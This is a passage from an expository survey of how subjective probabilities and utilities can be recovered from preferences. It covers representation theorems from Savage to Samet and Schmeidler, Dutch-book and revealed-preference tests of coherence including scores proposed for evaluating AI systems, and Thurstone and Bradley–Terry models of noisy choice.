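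These figures do predict choices. Kenneth Arrow proved that an investor who dislikes risk will buy at least a little of a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. If utility depends on the state, the expected return is undefined until someone selects a probability, and Karni and Schmeidler show that Arrow's result holds for the probability they select. Suppose an asset gains $1 if the person is alive and loses $10 if they are dead. With the original probability of 0.5, its expected return is a loss of $4.50, but with the richer person's selected probabilities it is a gain of about $0.48, and that person will buy a little of it. But as Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge, the selected probability need not represent what the agent believes, and it changes with the agent's wealth. Another convention, which sets the utilities of the best and worst consequences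 to 1 and 0 in every state, can select yet another probability.

Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind had earlier proposed gathering more information instead, by asking how the agent would choose if the states had stated probabilities. If mild and hard winters were equally likely, an agent with the first pair would be indifferent between the two bets on a coat. An agent with the second pair would value the bet on a mild winter at about 0.31 and the bet on a hard one at 1.25. The answers identify the agent's utilities, and its actual choices then reveal its probabilities. But these choices are hypothetical, and the method works only if the agent can set aside its own probabilities when answering.

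### Preferences between propositions

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey did without acts and consequences. His agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. Since every proposition describes a way the world might be, no constant acts are necessary. The mathematician Ethan Bolker provided the representation theorem. The *desirability* V of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, so if X and Y cannot both be true,

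V(X or Y) = [P(X) V(X) + P(Y) V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose a job applicant thinks the chance of an offer is 0.5, and assigns desirability 1 to getting an offer and −1 to not getting one. Then the proposition "offer or no offer", which is certain to be true, has desirability 0. The same ranking fits a probability of 0.75 for an offer, with desirability 2/3 for getting one and −2 for not getting one.

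This is an instance of a general transformation. Let the certain proposition have desirability 0, and choose any number c for which 1 + cV(X) is positive for every X. Then define

Q(X) = P(X) [1 + cV(X)] and W(X) = V(X) / [1 + cV(X)].

With c = 0.5, this turns the applicant's first pair into the second. The new pair always works because P(X) and P(X)V(X) both add up over mutually exclusive propositions, and therefore Q does too. Q(X)W(X) equals P(X)V(X), so the averaging rule still holds with Q and W in place of P and V. W rises whenever V does, so the ranking is the same. For example, "an offer, or no offer and a fair coin lands heads" has desirability 1/3 on the first pair and 2/7 on the second, but on both it lies between an offer and the certain proposition.

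For this applicant, c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the probability of an offer could be anything between 0 and 1. If the applicant's desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, any c other than 0 would make 1 + cV(X) negative for some proposition X. So c would have to be 0, and the pair would be unique apart from the unit and zero of desirability. But few agents can plausibly rank prospects that are good and bad without limit.

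Preferences between propositions do reveal some probabilities. If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them is fixed. An observer can compare their probabilities by joining each to a third, better proposition. The combination that includes the less likely of the two will be more desirable. Bolker's condition of *impartiality* requires this comparison to come out the same whichever third proposition is used. A condition like this is needed because averaging alone does not guarantee consistent probabilities. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* gives an example with three items worth 0, 1/2 and 1. The first two together are worth 1/4, the last two 3/4, and the first and third 3/8. Each figure is an average, but the implied weights (1 to 1, 1 to 1 and 5 to 3) conflict in the same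 way as the odds of the agent with three bets.

### Adding comparisons of likelihood

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Joyce's 1999 book, adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. If the applicant says that an offer is exactly as likely as no offer, only c = 0 remains possible. In general, when the agent can divide propositions finely enough, its comparisons of likelihood determine every probability, and its preferences then determine desirability apart from the zero and the unit. Joyce thinks it a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, so he sees no loss in taking beliefs as a separate starting point. But an observer can then no longer rely on choices alone, because the agent has to report its judgements of likelihood.

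Joyce's theorem also covers conditional preferences. For each supposition C, the agent ranks propositions by likelihood and by desirability. These rankings yield a unique probability and a desirability scale with its own zero and unit. Joyce notes that comparisons across suppositions may be intransitive at this stage, although every ranking within a supposition is transitive.

The observer needs two matching points to convert between two desirability scales, just as the freezing and boiling points of water relate Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are worth 10 and 0 on the scale for C, and Y₁ and Y₂ are worth 3 and 1 on the scale for D. If X₁ given C is as good as Y₁ given D, and X₂ given C is as good as Y₂ given D, then a value of v on D's scale corresponds to 5v − 5 on C's.

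We can check the result against the agent's beliefs. Suppose X₁ and X₂ exclude each other and are equally likely given C, and the same is true of Y₁ and Y₂ given D. "X₁ or X₂" is then worth 5 given C, and "Y₁ or Y₂" is worth 2 on D's scale, which corresponds to 5 on C's scale. If the agent prefers one to the other, its preferences conflict with its beliefs, and the two have no joint representation. Joyce's axiom of coherence rules out such conflicts. Another axiom requires that a fully specified outcome be equally good on every supposition, because supposing something should change an agent's beliefs but not its basic desires. A third requires overlapping scales to connect every supposition to every other, since two scales that never overlap have no points in common.

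### Supposing something and learning it

An agent that learns C gains evidence and changes its actual beliefs, while an agent that supposes C only works out what to believe on the assumption that C is true, without gaining evidence. Joyce distinguishes two kinds of supposition. Supposing that C *is* true leads to the beliefs the agent would have if it learned C. Supposing that C *were* true leads to beliefs about what would happen if C were true, which can differ from those the agent would have if it learned C.

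Joyce uses Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take or refuse an extra $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the agent's bank account if it predicted a refusal, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent values money in proportion to the amount and initially thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the $1,000,000 is there.

| | Refuse | Take |
|---|---|---|
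| Supposing that the agent does this | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Supposing that the agent were to do this | $500,000 | $501,000 |

In the first row, refusing is evidence that the account is full. In the second, the agent's choice does not affect what is already in the account, so taking the money is always $1,000 better. The agent values money the same way in both rows, and the rankings differ only because the two kinds of supposition lead to different beliefs. An experimenter who asks for a conditional preference therefore needs to specify the kind of supposition, or may mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in values.

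Joyce's theorem applies to both kinds, because its axioms don't specify how the agent arrives at its beliefs on each supposition. He takes this to show that *evidential* decision theory, which uses the first row, and *causal* decision theory, which uses the second, agree about value and disagree only about which beliefs to use when evaluating an act. The theorem can also cover acts the agent is certain it will not perform. Jeffrey's formula leaves the desirability of these acts undefined, so an agent that has decided on one option can't say which of the others is second best. For evidential theory, Joyce solves this by using conditional probabilities that are defined even when the condition has probability zero.

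### Adding conditional propositions

Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, makes probability unique without a separate ranking of likelihood. His agent also ranks conditional sentences, such as "if there is an offer, the job is in the applicant's home town", by how welcome they would be as news. In his later *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley gives the value of a conditional as

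V(if f then h) = P(f) [V(f and h) − V(f)].

The probability of f now appears outside any average, so an observer can solve for it. Suppose that, on the applicant's first pair, a job in the home town has desirability 2, a job elsewhere has desirability 0, and the two are equally likely given an offer. The conditional about the home town is then worth 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Under the transformation with c = 0.5, a job in the home town has desirability 1, so the conditional is worth 0.75 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.25. The proposition "an offer, or no offer and the coin lands heads" is worth 1/3 on the first pair and 2/7 on the second. An applicant with the first pair therefore prefers the conditional and one with the second prefers the other proposition, so this comparison distinguishes two pairs that no ranking of ordinary propositions could distinguish.

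The theory allows state-dependent utility, since the value of h may depend on f. But it needs *mitigation*, the condition that for any two propositions f and g, the agent can add something to f that makes it exactly as good as g. Joyce objects to such conditions in Fishburn's theory. If an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, nothing could make that prospect as good as a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Bradley agrees that the condition is strong, but says that it only makes the proof easier and doesn't affect the nature of the result.

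Bradley's treatment of conditionals is also controversial because it assumes that the probability of "if f then h" is the conditional probability of h given f. David Lewis and others showed that this is impossible if conditionals obey the ordinary logic of propositions, and Bradley responds by giving up that logic for conditionals. He also accepts that choices reflect attitudes to conditionals only indirectly, so his method, like Joyce's, relies partly on what agents report.

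### Finding the consequences from the preferences

In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2022) combine Jeffrey's ranking of events with Savage's consequences. They suppose that the agent has already chosen an act, so each state determines the consequence. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, which will accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. She ranks events by desirability, including those that matter only as evidence, such as which editor handles the paper.

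In Savage's theory, an observer has to guess which consequences the agent cares about, but here the observer can identify them from Eve's ranking. "The journal accepts the paper" is as desirable as "the journal accepts the paper and Alice handles it", and adding any other detail doesn't change its desirability either. "Alice handles the paper" is not a consequence, because adding that the journal accepts it makes it more desirable. Roughly, an event is a consequence if every more specific version of it is equally desirable and no broader event has this property.

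The ranking does not fully determine Eve's probabilities, however. Each of these pairs fits it:

| | Reject | Revise | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First utility | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second probability | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second utility | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

The second pair is an instance of the Bolker–Jeffrey transformation. It is more optimistic, because it makes better consequences more likely, but it gives Eve a smaller gain from acceptance over revision. Samet and Schmeidler prove that all the pairs that fit a ranking lie on a line ordered by optimism, and that more optimistic pairs always have smaller gains from the better consequences. In this example, the probability of a revision is always 1/3, while the probability of acceptance can be anything between 0 and 2/3. The probabilities *within* each consequence are unique, so the ranking determines how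 likely it is that Alice handled the paper if the journal accepts it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) show that varying the act removes the remaining freedom in choosing a pair. Suppose a second journal would accept the paper in exactly the states where the first rejects it, reject it where the first accepts it, and ask for a revision in the same states. The observer asks Eve how she would rank events if she had submitted there instead. On the first pair, "accept or reject" and "revise" are both worth 1/2. On the second, acceptance now has probability 1/6 and rejection 1/2, so "accept or reject" is worth only 1/4, while "revise" is worth 3/4, and the two pairs no longer give the same ranking. If Eve has a ranking for every act in a large enough family, and the rankings are consistent with one another, only one probability fits them all.

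The table compares what each theory requires of the agent with what the observer can then infer. "Utility" here includes desirability, and calling a utility "unique" means it is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

| Theory | What the agent must be able to rank | What is then unique |
|---|---|---|
| Savage | All acts, including every constant act | Probability and utility, if utility is the same in every state |
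| Gaifman and Liu | Acts with finitely many consequences, including two constant acts | Probability and the utility of acts, if the two constant consequences have the same utility in every state |
| Karni and Schmeidler | All acts, with consistent bets required only within groups of states | Probabilities within each group, but not the probabilities of the groups |
| Luce and Krantz | Acts conditional on different events | Probability and utility, even if utility depends on the state |
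| Bolker and Jeffrey | Propositions | Relative probabilities of equally desirable propositions; everything, if desirability has no upper or lower limit |
| Joyce | Propositions on different suppositions, by desirability and by likelihood | Probability on each supposition, and one utility |
| Bradley | Propositions, including conditional ones | Probability and utility |
| Samet and Schmeidler, one act | Events, given the act already chosen | Probabilities within each consequence |
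| Samet and Schmeidler, many acts | Events, for each act in a large family | Probability and utility |

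## Exact tests on a finite set of choices

The theorems so far assume that the agent ranks every act in some large, usually infinite, set. An observer has only a finite list of answers, so some axioms cannot be tested. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that no finite list can violate a continuity axiom. The testable axioms alone are too weak to guarantee a representation.

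Suppose an agent ranks bets on a race between five horses, all for the same prize. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proposed that such a ranking should be complete and transitive, should place no bet below one that can't win, and should keep two bets in the same order when the same extra horse is added to both. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts the five-state counterexample that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg used in 1959 to show that these conditions are not enough.

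To build a ranking of this kind, give horses 1 to 5 the weights 3.9, 0.9, 2.9, 2 and 6, and rank every bet by its total weight. Then swap two neighbours in the ranking, the bet on {1, 2, 3}, which weighs 7.7, and the bet on {4, 5}, which weighs 8. No other bet lies between them, so the ranking stays transitive. They cover all five horses, so no extra horse can join both sides. The new ranking meets de Finetti's conditions, but it includes four strict preferences that require:

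- p₁ > p₂ + p₃
- p₃ + p₄ > p₁ + p₂
- p₂ + p₅ > p₁ + p₃
- p₁ + p₂ + p₃ > p₄ + p₅

The left-hand sides and the right-hand sides both add up to 2p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃ + p₄ + p₅, so no probabilities fit. With a single prize, the ranking also satisfies the first five of Savage's axioms. Only the sixth, which requires infinitely many states, rules it out. An observer with finite data therefore has to check directly whether any probabilities and utilities fit the answers.

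### Comparisons as linear inequalities

This is easiest when the observer already knows the utilities. If every state has positive probability, f is at least as good as g given E exactly when

Σ_E P(s) [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] ≥ 0.

This is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities. For example, if the grower would rather pick than wait given a cold night, then 6P(frost) − 4P(cold without frost) ≥ 0, so the probability of frost given a cold night is at least 0.4.

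For the agent with three bets, the answers become p₂ − p₁ ≥ 0, p₃ − p₂ ≥ 0 and p₁ − p₃ > 0 (the two indifferences also imply the reverse inequalities, which aren't needed). The left-hand sides add up to zero, but the inequalities require a positive sum, so the three can't all hold.

Every failure has a proof of this kind. By a standard result about linear inequalities, a *theorem of the alternative*, exactly one of these is true:

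- Some probabilities, positive for every state, satisfy all the inequalities.
- The observer can multiply the inequalities by non-negative weights and add them up so that the total utility difference is zero or negative in every state. The total is also negative in at least one state, or at least one strict preference has a positive weight.

Each inequality corresponds to a bet the agent would accept, in which it exchanges g for f if E occurs. If these bets are multiplied by the weights and combined, the agent can never gain overall. A computer can find either the probabilities or the weights by *linear programming*, a fast method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

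For bets on events, the weights can be whole numbers, where a weight of 3 means using the same comparison three times. This gives Dana Scott's *cancellation condition*, which applies to any two lists of events, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ, such that every state belongs to as many of the As as of the Bs. If Aᵢ is at least as likely as Bᵢ for every i < n, then Bₙ must be at least as likely as Aₙ. The race violates this condition with lists of four events. A complete ranking of a finite set of events matches some probability exactly when it satisfies the condition for lists of every length, ranks no event below the impossible event, and ranks the certain event above the impossible one.

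Checking short lists of comparisons is not enough. Fishburn showed that for any number m of states from six up, some ranking violates the condition, but only on lists that use at least m − 1 different comparisons. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) use this result in *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* to prove that no finite set of axioms can replace the condition without a powerful extra rule of inference. Linear programming avoids the problem, since it doesn't need a list of axioms.

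Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, extend cancellation from events to acts. Their two lists of acts must yield the same consequences, equally often, in each state. The condition implies transitivity and the sure-thing principle, but those two do not imply it. In their counterexample there are two states and three consequences, and the agent prefers

- best in state 1 and middle in state 2 to the reverse,
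- middle in state 1 and worst in state 2 to the reverse, and
- worst in state 1 and best in state 2 to the reverse.

In each state, the three preferred acts yield each consequence once, and so do the three rejected acts. The two sets of acts must therefore have the same total value, even if a consequence has different values in the two states.

### Where the problem stops being linear

Comparisons across events are harder. If f given A is at least as good as g given B, then clearing the fractions gives

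P(B) Σ_A P(s) u(f(s)) ≥ P(A) Σ_B P(s) u(g(s)),

which multiplies unknown probabilities by each other. Suppose an agent thinks that "rain and wind" is as likely as not, and that rain given wind is exactly as likely as wind. Then the probability of wind squared is 1/2, so wind has probability 1/√2, or about 0.71. Unconditional comparisons can never force an irrational probability like this.

Ibeling and colleagues study logical combinations of comparisons, such as "A is more likely than B, or C is more likely than D". They show that deciding by computer whether any probabilities fit is NP-complete when the comparisons are unconditional, which makes it about as hard as many familiar scheduling problems. With conditional comparisons, it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which researchers believe is harder.

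An experimenter can avoid the products by asking for values instead of comparisons. If the agent values f given A at v, then Σ_A P(s)[u(f(s)) − v] = 0, which is linear again.

Unknown utilities cause the same difficulty even within a single event, because each term is an unknown probability times an unknown utility. Petturiti and Vantaggi's procedure for estimating their model from an agent's answers involves such products and requires a programme with quadratic constraints. An observer who allows utility to depend on the state can treat P(s)u(x, s) as a single unknown, which makes within-event comparisons linear. But the comparisons then test only whether the agent adds up values across states.

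### De Finetti's test for stated probabilities

An observer who asks directly for probabilities can test them without knowing any utilities. The agent states a probability pᵢ for each event Eᵢ, and a bettor may take either side of a bet at that price. With a stake of bᵢ, the bettor gains bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if Eᵢ occurs and loses bᵢpᵢ if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The test looks for the largest gain the bettor can guarantee:

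L = max over stakes of [min over states of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where 1ᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ occurs and 0 otherwise. This is a linear programme. By de Finetti's theorem, L is 0 exactly when some probability agrees with all the answers.

Suppose the grower gives frost a probability of 0.3, cold without frost 0.2, and a cold night of either kind 0.6. The bettor stakes 1/3 on each of the first two events and 1/3 against the third, and gains 1/30, or about 0.033, whatever the weather. By the duality of linear programmes, L is also the smallest d for which changing each answer by at most d makes them all coherent. Here, changing the answers to about 0.333, 0.233 and 0.567 makes them coherent.

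L therefore measures the largest correction the agent needs but not how many it needs, so an agent with one error of this size gets the same score as an agent with fifty unrelated ones. L also doesn't measure accuracy. An agent that is 99% sure it will snow in the Sahara tomorrow, and 1% sure it won't, scores 0.

Andrews proposes L as one of three scores for evaluating AI systems, and possibly for training them by penalising incoherence. The observer can generate the questions automatically and doesn't need to know the right answers. Because the theorem's condition is both necessary and sufficient, a system that passes can't fail any other test of the same standard on the same answers.

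### Conditional bets and events of probability zero

A bet on E given H at price p wins 1 − p if both events occur, loses p if H occurs without E, and is called off if H does not occur. The answer P(E|H) = p therefore becomes the linear equation P(E and H) − p P(H) = 0. Like the chain rule, this equation allows any p if P(H) is 0.

Suppose the grower is certain there will be no flood, but says that a flood would be shallow with probability 3/4 and deep with probability 1/2. Putting all the probability on "no flood" satisfies every equation, even though the two conditional probabilities add up to more than 1. No bettor can profit in every state either. Someone who sells the grower both conditional bets for £1.25 pays back £1 if there is a flood, making £0.25, but gains nothing if there isn't.

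Gilio and Sanfilippo (2018), in *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events*, use a definition that covers this case. Answers are coherent only if no combination of the bets makes the agent lose in every state where at least one of those bets is on. To check this, they describe a procedure that works in layers:

1. Consider only the states where at least one bet is on. Look for non-negative weights on these states that add up to 1 and satisfy all the equations. If there are none, the answers are incoherent.
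2. Find the conditions H that have weight zero in every solution. If there are none, the answers are coherent.
3. Keep only the answers that depend on those conditions, and return to step 1.

In the flood example, the first round puts all the weight on "no flood". The second round keeps only the two answers about a flood and rejects them because 3/4 and 1/2 don't add up to 1. If the agent with three bets again answers 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3, it fails in the first round. The equations are p₁ = p₂, p₂ = p₃ and p₁ = 2p₃, so all three weights would have to be zero. Allowing events of probability zero therefore does not help that agent.

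These tests assume that the agent would buy or sell a bet at the same price, which an ambiguity-averse agent may not do. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent that judges bets by their worst case values a $1 bet on black at $0, one on yellow at $0, and one on black-or-yellow at $0.67. These values are the most the agent would pay, and nobody can exploit it unless it also sells at those prices. If an observer treats them as probabilities, however, L is 2/9, or about 0.22, which is a very bad score.

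Coletti, Petturiti and Vantaggi (2019), in *Dutch book rationality conditions for conditional preferences under ambiguity*, adapt the test to such agents. They consider *conditional gambles*, which are sums of money that depend on the state, given some event. Utility is proportional to money, and the agent need not be able to compare every pair of gambles. Their separate Dutch-book conditions for pessimists and optimists characterise the preferences that fit a pessimistic or an optimistic conditional expectation. Several such expectations may fit the same preferences, but only one does if the agent has a fair price for every conditional gamble. Their betting scheme charges a penalty for betting on strict preferences, which an indifferent agent would have no reason to pay.

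### Dividing a budget between states

Andrews's other two scores use choices about how to spend a budget. Suppose there are two states, and the agent can buy claims that each pay £1 in one of them. A purchase of (2, 1) pays £2 in state 1 and £1 in state 2. The agent makes two purchases:

- At prices of 2 for a claim on state 1 and 1 for a claim on state 2, it buys (2, 1) and spends 5.
- At prices of 1 and 2, it buys (1, 4) and spends 9.

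If an agent buys x when it could have afforded y, it reveals that x is at least as good as y. If y would have cost less than x, x must be strictly better, assuming the agent always wants more money. Choices violate the *Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) if a chain of such comparisons ranks x at least as high as y, but another purchase reveals that y is strictly better than x.

The agent passes the test. At the second prices, it chose (1, 4) when (2, 1) would have cost only 4, so it strictly prefers (1, 4). Its choice at the first prices doesn't contradict this, because (1, 4) would have cost 6 and the agent spent only 5.

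Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility that increases with every payoff explains them all. The proof looks for a value uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase xᵢ, at prices qᵢ, such that for every i and j

uⱼ − uᵢ ≤ λᵢ qᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where qᵢ·x is the cost of x at the prices qᵢ. For the two purchases, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −5λ₂. One solution is u₁ = 0, u₂ = 5, λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = 1. It gives a utility that explains both purchases, where x and y are the payoffs in states 1 and 2:

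U(x, y) = min{5(2x + y − 5), x + 2y − 4}.

The first term is at most 0 on the first budget, the second term is at most 5 on the second budget, and the agent's purchases reach these limits.

Passing is weak evidence here, because the two budgets leave so little room for a violation that an agent picking a random point on each budget line would pass GARP about 97% of the time. A serious test needs many budgets that cross one another. GARP also treats payoffs in different states as different goods, so this utility need not involve any beliefs about how likely each state is.

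*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how far an agent is from satisfying GARP. Suppose the second purchase is (1, 2) instead of (1, 4), so the agent spends 5 each time. Each purchase would have cost only 4 at the other's prices, so the choices imply that each is strictly better than the other. The index is the largest fraction e that removes this contradiction when the observer counts a bundle as affordable only if it costs at most e times what the agent spent. Here e is 4/5.

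The index can miss a violation when a purchase lies exactly on another's budget line. An agent that buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) violates GARP, but any reduction in the first budget, however small, makes (2, 1) unaffordable, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from continuous distributions and the agent spends its whole budget. Other indices, based on how much money a trader could extract from the agent, are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in a purchase, which makes them awkward to use in training.

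### One belief and one concave utility

To find out whether one probability and one utility for money explain the purchases, an observer needs a stronger test. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, provide it for agents with *concave* utility, for whom each extra pound is worth no more than the last. If such an agent buys claims on each state and its utility is smooth, then in every state

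P(s) u′(xₛ) = λqₛ,

where u′ is the value of a little more money and λ is the same for all states in one purchase.

In the first purchase, the agent buys more claims on state 1 although they cost twice as much. The equation gives P(1)/P(2) = 2u′(1)/u′(2), which is at least 2 because u′ never rises, so the agent must think state 1 is at least twice as likely as state 2. In the second purchase, P(2)/P(1) = 2u′(1)/u′(4), so the agent must think state 2 is at least twice as likely as state 1. No single belief explains both purchases, even though they satisfy GARP.

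The general condition, the *Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility*, applies to lists of payoff pairs with the larger payoff on the left. Every state and every purchase must appear equally often on the left and the right, so that the unknown probabilities and λs cancel. An observer divides the price of each left-hand claim by the price of the right-hand claim in its pair, and the product of these ratios must never exceed 1.

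| Pair | Larger payoff | Smaller payoff | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 2 in state 1 | 1 in state 2 | 2/1 |
| Second purchase | 4 in state 2 | 1 in state 1 | 2/1 |

The product is 4, so the agent's purchases violate the axiom. Echenique and Saito prove that purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some belief and some increasing, concave utility explain them.

They also overcome the problem of multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown utilities. Taking logarithms turns the equation into

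log P(s) + log u′(xₛ) = log λ + log qₛ,

which is linear in the unknown logarithms. Concavity survives this step because it only requires that u′ never rise as the payoff increases, and the same is then true of its logarithm. The method does not extend easily to several goods in each state, where concavity is a more complicated condition.

The same approach can connect purchases made on different suppositions. If the agent buys claims supposing E, each probability in the equation becomes P(s)/P(E), and λ can absorb the factor P(E). Suppose that, given state 1 or 2, the agent buys more of the claim on state 1 even though it has twice the price of the claim on state 2. It does the same with state 2 given state 2 or 3, and with state 3 given state 1 or 3. Each purchase is reasonable by itself, but together they require state 1 to be at least twice as likely as state 2, state 2 at least twice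 as likely as state 3, and state 3 at least twice as likely as state 1. The product of the price ratios is 8, which rules out a joint representation with concave utility.

### How large is the failure?

To score the purchases, Andrews relaxes the axiom by ignoring close comparisons. A payoff x counts as larger than y only if e times x is larger than y, where e is at most 1. The index E is the largest e at which the purchases pass. In the worked case, every list of pairs that breaks the axiom needs the 2 in state 1 to count as larger than a payoff of 1. That comparison holds only when e is above 0.5, so E is 0.5.

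The table keeps the first purchase, (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and varies the second, which the agent makes at prices (1, 2).

| Second purchase | GARP | Afriat's index | A separate concave utility for each state | One belief and one concave utility | Andrews's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Fails | 0.8 | Fails | Fails | 0.5 |
| (1, 4) | Passes | 1 | Fails | Fails | 0.5 |
| (3, 4) | Passes | 1 | Passes | Fails | 0.75 |
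| (4, 3) | Passes | 1 | Passes | Passes | 1 |

Afriat's index doesn't distinguish between the last three agents. Andrews's index gives the first two the same score, although no utility explains the first agent's purchases. Andrews's index depends on how far apart the payoffs are, not on how badly the prices conflict. If the prices in the worked case were (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), the price product would be only about 1.02, but E would still be 0.5.

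An index from 2023 by Echenique, Imai and Saito instead measures how much the agent's beliefs, or equivalently the prices, would have to vary between purchases. By this measure the first three agents are equally incoherent, because each would need odds on state 1 four times as high at the first purchase as at the second. Andrews prefers E for training because it changes continuously with positive payoffs, whereas the 2023 index depends only on the order of the payoffs. Reporting both seems better for evaluation.

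Experiments with people show how much the stronger test adds. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested students in a laboratory and a general sample of the US population. Most participants made purchases consistent with some utility. They also responded to prices in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not strongly enough to be consistent with it.

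### Allowing for other kinds of agent

An agent that fails the Echenique–Saito test may still be reasonable, since money might be worth more to it in one state than in another. The observer can allow for this by comparing payoffs only within the same state. Echenique and Saito show that choices satisfy this weaker condition if and only if they can be explained by a separate concave utility in each state.

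Letting utility differ between states can explain the choices of the agent that buys (3, 4). Suppose that, after weighting by probability, each pound in state 1 is worth 4 up to £2 and 1 after that, while each pound in state 2 is always worth 2. Both purchases are then optimal. It cannot explain the choices of the agent that buys (1, 4), because the observer can pair 2 with 1 in state 1, and 4 with 1 in state 2, and the price product is still 4.

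The failure may also come from assuming concavity, because some agents like risk. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) describes a condition, due to Larry Epstein, that doesn't depend on the agent's attitude to risk. At the first prices, the agent in the worked case could have swapped its payoffs and bought (1, 2) for 4 instead of 5. It didn't, so it must think state 1 more likely. At the second prices, it could have bought (4, 1) for 6 instead of 9, so it must think state 2 more likely. No single probability fits both choices, however much the agent likes risk. Epstein's condition is necessary but not sufficient, so passing it doesn't establish that a single probability exists.

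Echenique describes a method by Polisson and colleagues for testing expected utility without assuming concavity. It replaces each infinite budget with a finite grid built from zero and the payoffs the agent has chosen. If the probabilities are known, the test is again a set of linear inequalities. The method also covers several theories of ambiguity aversion, but for some of them the calculation becomes impractical.

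Ambiguity aversion doesn't explain the worked case either. When a worst-case agent gains more in state 1, it uses the lowest probability for state 1 in its set, so the first purchase requires that probability to be at least 2/3. In the second purchase the agent gains more in state 2, so it uses the highest probability for state 1, which must be at most 1/3. No set of probabilities meets both requirements, because its lowest probability for state 1 would have to exceed its highest.

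Echenique and Saito note that expected utility and the worst-case theory are sometimes indistinguishable, as they always are with two purchases over two states. Distinguishing them takes more purchases, but the exact condition that Echenique reports for worst-case agents with concave utility covers only two states. In the experiments by Echenique and colleagues, allowing for worst-case preferences explained no more of the participants' choices than expected utility did.

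The choice of test therefore depends on which departures from expected utility the observer will accept, and it is best to decide this before seeing the data. The observer must also decide which answers belong to one agent. Andrews recommends giving an AI system a single role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because answers in different roles need not agree. Within a batch, Andrews would describe the same problem in several ways and count any inconsistency between the answers as a violation. An exact test then does not distinguish a system that makes occasional mistakes from one whose preferences really conflict.

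## Separating noise from incoherence in repeated pairwise choices

People and AI systems often answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose an agent faces each pair of options 100 times and chooses A over B 60 times, B over C 60 times and C over A 52 times, so that its majority choices form a cycle. An agent that tossed a coin to decide between C and A would choose C at least 52 times in about 38% of such experiments, so the cycle may be due to chance. To distinguish chance from incoherence, the observer needs a model of how a coherent agent can give varying answers.

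### One ranking with random errors

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the classic model in 1927. Each option i has a fixed utility θᵢ, which the agent misjudges by a random amount εᵢ on each trial, and the agent chooses i over j if θᵢ + εᵢ > θⱼ + εⱼ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing i over j is

pᵢⱼ = Φ[(θᵢ − θⱼ) / (σ√2)],

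where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula:

pᵢⱼ = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)].

The fit to choices between bets in the first section uses this rule. The two models make very similar predictions. If A beats B two times in three, and B beats C equally often, then A should beat C 80% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model and about 81% under Thurstone's.

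Both models satisfy two conditions that an observer can check without estimating any utilities:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if the agent chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then it chooses x over z at least half the time.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: in the same circumstances, it chooses x over z at least as often as it chooses x over y, and at least as often as it chooses y over z.

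The strong condition holds whenever the errors are independent and have the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. The chance of choosing x over z then depends only on the gap between their utilities and never falls as the gap grows. This gap is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z, so it is at least as large as either.

An agent can satisfy both conditions and still fit the Bradley–Terry model badly. The agent in the first section split 50–50 between states 1 and 2, 50–50 between 2 and 3, and 90–10 between 1 and 3. If these are its true rates, they violate even the weak condition, because the agent chooses 3 over 2 and 2 over 1 half the time but 3 over 1 only 10% of the time. But a hundred choices can't distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 51%. If the agent's true rates are 51% for 1 over 2, 51% for 2 over 3, and 90% for 1 over 3, both conditions hold, and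 the poor fit is evidence against Bradley and Terry's formula but not against a single ranking.

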